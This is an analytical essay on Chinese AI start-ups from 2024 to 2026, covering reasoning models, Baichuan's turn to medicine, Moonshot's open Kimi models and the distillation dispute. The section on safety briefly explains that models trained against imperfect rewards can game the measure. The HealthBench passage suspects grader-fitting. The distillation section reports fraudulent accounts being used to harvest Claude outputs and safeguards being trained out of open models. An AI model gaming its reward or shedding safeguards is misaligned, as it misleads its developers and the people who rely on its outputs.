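Zhu Jun of Shengshu measured progress on a five-level scale: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisers. He placed o1 at the second level, and only for some tasks. Zhang Peng of GeekPark asked whether the new method would generalise, and Zhu replied that nobody yet had a clear path. A program can check a proof or a piece of code, so it is easy to reward the model for getting one right. In driving or creative writing, people disagree about what a good result is. Training can reward each reasoning step as well as the final answer, but experts then have to label the steps, which is slow and difficult.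 Zhu still expected agents within 18 months and perhaps early signs of innovators. He thought better simulators would help carry the method into new fields faster than after AlphaGo.

Yang agreed with much of this but drew a bolder conclusion. He said people had worried that the best internet data was used up and that adding more data brought smaller gains. Many researchers had worked on reinforcement learning without knowing whether it would scale alongside the other stages of training. He thought o1 largely answered that question. Asked what he hoped for in the next 18 months, he named "open reinforcement learning", in which a system plans and completes tasks with users in real environments. He called it probably the last major problem to solve before AGI.

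Zhu's answer is a reason to be cautious about that claim. If the difficulty is defining success for open-ended tasks, the last problem includes most of the others. Jiang's list was longer than Yang's. He also wanted one model that could both understand and generate video, which he thought a robot would need as its "brain", and he noted that even GPT-4o could not generate video.

Yang conceded that the improvements in o1 were less linear and less certain than those in GPT-4, which had scaled predictably. Computation is harder to budget for when its gains are less predictable, especially for a start-up that can afford only a few attempts.

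### Computing needs and openings for start-ups

All three guests expected the new method to need more computing power. Jiang gave the most detailed account, separating what he thought certain from what he did not. He was sure that answering questions would take far more computation, since each reply now involved a long stretch of reasoning. He was also sure that training would keep growing, because a model can generate practice data for itself without limit. He said OpenAI had used tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips for several months, without giving a source. (The transcript calls the result a "strawberry-picking model", evidently a mistranslation of Strawberry, OpenAI's project name for o1.)

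Jiang was unsure about model size. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times the computation, compared with ten times for increasing the data alone. Many people believed that returns diminished beyond about a trillion parameters. Jiang thought reinforcement learning might increase the benefit of a larger model enough to justify the extra computation, but said somebody still had to test this.

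He was torn about start-ups. A new paradigm left a great deal to invent, but fewer companies would be able to afford to compete in base models, on which the largest companies were spending tens of billions of dollars a year. He advised against giving up, at least for those whose goal was AGI, and saw plenty of room in applications. Two months earlier, Liang had told Yu that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but export bans on advanced chips were. None of the Apsara guests mentioned export controls. Liang also estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because weaker model design and training doubled the requirement and less efficient use of data doubled it again.

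Yang saw more opportunities than Jiang did. He said companies with enough computing power could look for new algorithms, while those with less could reach top performance in a specialised field by adjusting a model after pre-training. He had been less optimistic in February, when he expected fine-tuning to disappear and warned that a company working only on applications might be crushed within a year. The two views would be compatible if he saw specialised training as a temporary opportunity, but he didn't say so at Apsara.

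He also thought products would have to change, because a model that reasons for longer makes people wait. He expected instant chat to be replaced by an assistant that takes on a longer task and returns with the result. When Zhang asked what he would look for as an investor, Yang said daily users and retention were useful measures, but he put more weight on whether the product offered something ChatGPT did not and whether its market would grow as models improved. He said better models might shrink the business of prompt engineering, the craft of wording instructions for a model.

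Even optimists made modest forecasts of how many start-ups would survive. Liang thought two or three of DeepSeek's six main rivals might survive. In his interview about o1, Wang was confident that at least one model start-up would succeed against the large companies.

### No discussion of safety

Nobody at Apsara asked or answered a question about safety. Yang came closest when he said that hallucinations could harm a reasoning model's performance, which he treated as a technical fault to fix. Zhu's point about unclear rewards also has safety implications, which the panel did not discuss. A model trained to maximise an imperfect measure of success can learn to satisfy the measure in ways its developers did not want, and the risk matters more once the model acts in real environments, as Yang hoped it soon would. Cheng and Global Times also report no remarks on safety from the founders at the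 June conference. ChinaTalk's introduction to its translation of Yu's interview noted that DeepSeek's mission statement did not mention safety.

### Yang's remarks in November

At Apsara, Yang had declined to say what Moonshot would release in the next three months, saying only that he wanted the company to lead the world in one or two areas. In November 2024, Moonshot introduced k0-math, a reasoning model for mathematics. Yang told the press that month that pre-training had room for another half to one generation of models, and that scaling would continue through reinforcement learning.

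This extends his general confidence in scaling, a term he had already used in February to include reinforcement learning, but it revises what he had said about pre-training. He had partly predicted this shift when he told Overseas Unicorn that models would soon rely largely on data they had generated themselves. He said then that companies that mastered this might cut the cost of the data used to adjust a model's behaviour by several orders of magnitude.

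But in February he had also argued that good enough next-token prediction would lead to AGI, and that models had to grow by at least another hundred to a thousand times. By common outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 70 times more computing power than GPT-3. If Yang meant a generation of that size, his November figure left pre-training room to grow by only 8 to 70 times, well short of the growth he had called for. At Apsara he also described researchers who did not know whether reinforcement learning would scale, which is hard to reconcile with the "about 0" risk of failure he had given the scaling law seven months earlier.

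Moonshot chose mathematics, the most favourable subject, for its first attempt. Training data are fairly easy to generate, as Yang had noted in February, and a program can check the answers. A good result from k0-math could show that Moonshot had learned to apply the method, but not whether the same training would work for the open-ended tasks Yang wanted to tackle next.

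## How Baichuan and Moonshot changed course, 2025 and 2026

On 14 August 2025 GeekPark published its second long interview with Wang Xiaochuan, under the headline about no longer pleasing others. By then Baichuan had stopped competing to build the best general model and turned to medicine. It had released a medical model, Baichuan-M2, four days earlier. Wang also had investors to persuade, because the company was preparing to raise money at a valuation of $2.75 billion, according to *China's Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model That Outperforms OpenAI* (zhangxinyue, 2025).

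The full text of the interview is unavailable. Wang also explained himself in a letter to all staff in April 2025 and in remarks to the press, including the business outlet 36Kr, in May 2026. TMTPost quotes several of the May remarks without naming the outlet that obtained them, so some may not come from 36Kr.

### Why Wang turned to medicine

In March 2025 Baichuan dismissed the team that sold its models to financial companies. A month later Wang told staff that the company had taken on too many things at once and had started commercial work too early, as the trade outlet Datayuan reports in *大模型“六小虎”，现在都活得咋样？* (2026) ("How are the 'six little tigers' of large models doing now?"). In May 2026 he said his biggest mistake had been to pursue general models, medicine and commercial work at the same time, which a young company could hardly manage.

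That explains why Baichuan had to drop something, but not why it kept medicine. According to Tech Buzz China, Wang said that medicine is not a narrow niche, because any AI technique has a use there, and that today's AI would not overwhelm the field. His first claim weakens the second, because if every advance in general AI helps in medicine, companies with the best general models can enter the field too. ByteDance and Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, both launched medical assistant apps within weeks of M2. TMTPost argues that hospitals will prefer whichever company has the strongest model. This may underrate the advantages a specialist can build up, such as hospital contracts and doctors' trust, but the breadth of medicine does not show that Baichuan would gain them faster than its rivals.

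He also had a personal reason. In May 2026 he said that staying with general models might have brought a glorious stock market listing without making him less anxious. TMTPost suspects he was consoling himself. But the remark fits GeekPark's headline from nine months earlier, before either Zhipu or MiniMax had listed.

Nearly all of Wang's co-founders opposed the decision, but he had a veto. They thought Baichuan could still compete in general models and, according to Damo Finance, worried about its ability to raise money. Ru Liyun, the last of them to leave, had wanted to concentrate on coding, where Anthropic later did very well. In May 2026, Wang said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had understood the technology deeply and had been proved right. TMTPost reads this as an indirect admission that Ru had a point.

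Baichuan gave up a substantial business. A former employee told TMTPost that its revenue in 2024 was far higher than Zhipu's, with API sales of more than 100 million yuan. Datayuan's figures for Zhipu make it believable that Baichuan had higher API sales, though not necessarily higher total revenue. Zhipu's revenue grew by 399.7% to 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026, which implies about 191 million a year earlier. API sales made up 15% of the earlier figure, or roughly 29 million yuan, and rose to 825 million in the first half of 2026.

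Baichuan might never have grown like that. By the former employee's own account, its API income was far below the cost of training its models, and in 2024 few people in the industry expected a start-up to keep up with OpenAI. A researcher at a large company told TMTPost that start-ups most feared spending everything on matching GPT-4, only for OpenAI or a large Chinese company to release an equally good model for free.

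### Medicine and the original plan

In DoNews's list of its Baichuan stories, *百川智能*, no headline mentions medicine until 8 March 2025, when DoNews reported that Baichuan was abandoning its enterprise business and would train no new general model. The list starts with the "Chinese OpenAI" of April 2023. In October of that year Baichuan formally entered the enterprise market with a model that could read 350,000 Chinese characters at once, and in December it offered companies customised models. It launched a general assistant, Baixiaoying, in May 2024, and on 31 October 2024 a package to help businesses adopt large models. Damo Finance nevertheless presents the turn to medicine as closely matching Wang's founding pledge, and Wang had put his own money into medical ventures before Baichuan existed.

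Headlines can miss work that got little publicity, and LatePost's podcast with Wang on AI and medicine came out a month before the layoffs. But Wang's remarks in May 2026 are also evidence against a single plan, because he described medicine as one of several lines that Baichuan had pursued at the same time. Medicine seems to have been his long-term ambition and one of the company's projects. It became the company's strategy only after the general business had started to look unaffordable.

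### Baichuan's medical models

M2 has 32 billion parameters. Baichuan built it from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, according to Baichuan's model card, *Baichuan-M2-32B*. Wang had predicted in 2023 that most companies would use open models, as Baichuan now did.

Baichuan then added medical material to the model's training, while trying to preserve its general abilities, and followed this with several rounds of reinforcement learning. The difficulty, which Zhu Jun had described at Apsara, was that a program cannot easily assess whether a doctor handled a conversation well. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), the technical paper, notes that models which pass written medical examinations often do much worse at real clinical decisions, because an examination supplies all the facts at once. Baichuan therefore had the model question a simulated patient and scored its performance on several dimensions,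 using what the paper calls a verifier system.

The main test was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI in which an automated grader marks each answer against criteria written by doctors. According to zhangxinyue, M2 scored 60.1, ahead of the 57.6 of OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. On a harder subset it scored 34.7, and only one other model had passed 32. These are strong results for a model small enough to run, in compressed form, on a single consumer graphics card. They are weaker evidence about care. Baichuan trained M2 against detailed scoring criteria, and HealthBench also uses detailed scoring criteria, so part of the gain may come from learning how to satisfy such a grader. (zhangxinyue also reports a 58.5% increase in speed "in critical care and outpatient scenarios". The model card shows that the figure is for the rate at which one version produces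 text for a single user.)

Baichuan released M3 as an open model on 13 January 2026, claiming that it took patient histories better than human doctors and invented facts less often than any rival. Nine days later, the company released M3 Plus, which ties its statements to medical evidence. Baichuan put its hallucination rate at 2.6% and offered the API free to institutions that serve medical staff. It released M4 on 22 May 2026, claiming first place on HealthBench and two other rankings, and a hallucination rate of 3.3%. DoNews does not specify the tests behind the two rates, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean that M4 is less accurate than M3 Plus. Even a rate of 2.6% can matter a great deal in medicine if the errors concern something as important as a drug dose.

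### Baichuan in late 2026

Datayuan puts Baichuan's staff at fewer than 200, down from a peak of about 450. Baichuan no longer discloses its revenue, and its last published valuation, 20 billion yuan, dates from July 2024. Hong Tao, who had built the commercial team, left in December 2024, three months before the layoffs, so the turn to medicine does not explain every executive departure. The vice-president for the medical business has also left.

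Wang plans to earn money from three groups, according to Damo Finance. Patients would pay for services in Baixiaoyi, an app that acts as a family doctor. Drug companies would pay for software that follows patients through their treatment and helps the drugs work better. Hospitals would pay for help attracting patients and getting them to return and follow advice. Wang says Ant's rival app Afu benefits more from its huge existing traffic than from technology, whereas Baichuan wants the approval of both patients and experts. But Ant can reach far more patients, and Baichuan's plan to sell services through Baixiaoyi depends on reaching them.

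Baichuan's clearest recent success is with a public customer. On 30 November 2026 TMTPost reported, in *百川M4接入山东省级医疗AI平台完成私有化部署* ("Baichuan's M4 joins Shandong's provincial medical AI platform"), that M4 runs at the province's own supercomputing centre, for demonstration projects in diagnosis and chronic disease. The report gives no price. Baichuan may also be widening its range again, after resolving to do only medicine. TMTPost says it is testing Nia Teams, a workplace product in which people and AI work together.

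### DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's open models

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Moonshot released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, within two hours, but according to Datayuan, R1 got all the attention. The Kimi app's monthly users fell from 21.65 million to 9.03 million during 2025. Moonshot also went 16 months without new funding, and its valuation rose only from $3.3 billion to $4.3 billion in that time.

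R1 undermined the argument for keeping a start-up's best model closed, because customers were unlikely to pay for a closed model if a free one was as good. By Datayuan's count, three of the six best-known start-ups had released open models before R1, all small or medium-sized. The other three, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun, had released none. By mid-2025, no start-up still competing in general models kept its flagship closed.

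Another of the six, 01.AI, stopped training very large models. In January 2025 it moved most of its pre-training team into a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, later disclosed that the company had decided in May 2024 to give up very large models. Yet in October 2024 he had publicly promised that it would never abandon pre-training. Lee had good reason to keep the decision quiet, because customers and employees might have left. Founders' statements about strategy can therefore be out of date when they make them.

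Moonshot took the opposite course and released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open-weight model, in July 2025. In February 2024 Yang had predicted that open models would stay behind closed ones and would come mostly from companies that had fallen behind. K2 fits the second prediction better than the first, because Moonshot had just lost its audience to DeepSeek.

Datayuan explains Moonshot's change of course as a commercial bet that a larger model, open weights and strength in coding would together attract developers around the world, who would then pay to use the model through Moonshot's API. Moonshot loses less revenue by giving away the weights than it might seem, because most customers will still pay someone to run the model. K2's successor, K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than the chips in an ordinary office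 server can hold in memory. The risk is that customers pay another cloud company, which can offer the same model without having paid to train it.

The strategy has worked so far. Moonshot's annualised recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions and usage over a full year, passed $100 million in March 2026 and $1 billion in August. More than 70% came from the API. Yang set up Moonshot to serve consumers, but it now depends mainly on developers and their employers. According to Datayuan, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2026 that Moonshot was valued at about $50 billion and planned to list in Hong Kong in early 2027.

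Neither GeekPark nor Founder Park is confirmed to have spoken with Yang in 2025 or 2026, so neither is known to have asked him why he changed his mind about open models.

### Kimi K3

K3 set a record for the size of an open model and has a context window of a million tokens. Sources disagree about its release date. Caixin's *月之暗面杨植麟* (2026) ("Moonshot's Yang Zhilin") dates the open release to 26 July 2026, but China News Service's *让马斯克拿不准，让黄仁勋和美国政府唱反调，月之暗面的杨植麟到底是谁？* (2026) ("Who exactly is Moonshot's Yang Zhilin?") was already describing a week of excitement about K3 on 24 July. Moonshot may have offered the model through its own service first and published the weights later.

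China News Service reports that American AI shares lost about $470 billion in value within 72 hours of the launch, and that Zhipu's shares fell by more than 42% in two trading days. The launch was an obvious reason for Zhipu's fall, though it may not have been the only one, because Zhipu now earned most of its revenue from the same kind of API sales. K3 also reached first place in an international ranking for coding, according to Datayuan. By September, StepFun's Step 5 Preview had tied with it for second place among open models on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis.

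The launch revived calls in the United States for a ban on Chinese open models. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them. He has a commercial interest in their use, because Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model, regardless of who trained it.

### How far behind the American laboratories

Six months before K3, Yang and Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu and once Yang's teacher at Tsinghua, had both spoken at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. Tang doubted that China had narrowed the gap with the United States. He thought the success of Chinese open models had made people complacent, because most of the large American models were closed, and he said the gap might even be growing. Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong two days earlier. Tang therefore had nothing to gain from sounding pessimistic, which makes his remark more credible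 than most forecasts in these conversations.

Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years at no more than 20%. He said American companies had perhaps ten to a hundred times as much computing power and put much of it into research on the next generation, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more hopeful. He thought Chinese teams could quickly reproduce anything someone else had shown to work, but that leading would depend on better chip-making machines, customers willing to pay and more people ready to take risks on new ideas.

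K3 supports Yao's point about catching up. It does not refute Tang, because a benchmark can compare K3 only with models that American companies have made available for testing.

### The dispute over distillation

Some of the American companies object to how their Chinese rivals caught up. One objection is to distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, and attributed over 3.4 million of these to Moonshot.

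Besides objecting to the breach of its terms, Anthropic argues that distillation weakens American export controls on chips, since a laboratory can obtain abilities that would otherwise take far more computing power to develop. It also argues that the copies may lack the original's safeguards, such as refusals to help with weapons. This concern is greater for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train away the remaining safeguards.

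One argument in the Chinese companies' defense, which Anthropic concedes, is that distillation is a common and legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. Another is that breaking a supplier's terms is not the same as stealing its model. American developers also trained their own systems on huge amounts of text whose authors had never agreed to it.

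It is harder to judge how much Moonshot gained. Volume is a poor measure, because a small set of excellent examples used late in training can strongly affect how a model reasons and uses tools. If the 3.4 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total 17 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pre-trained K2. Measuring the gain directly would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only Moonshot could do that with its own models.
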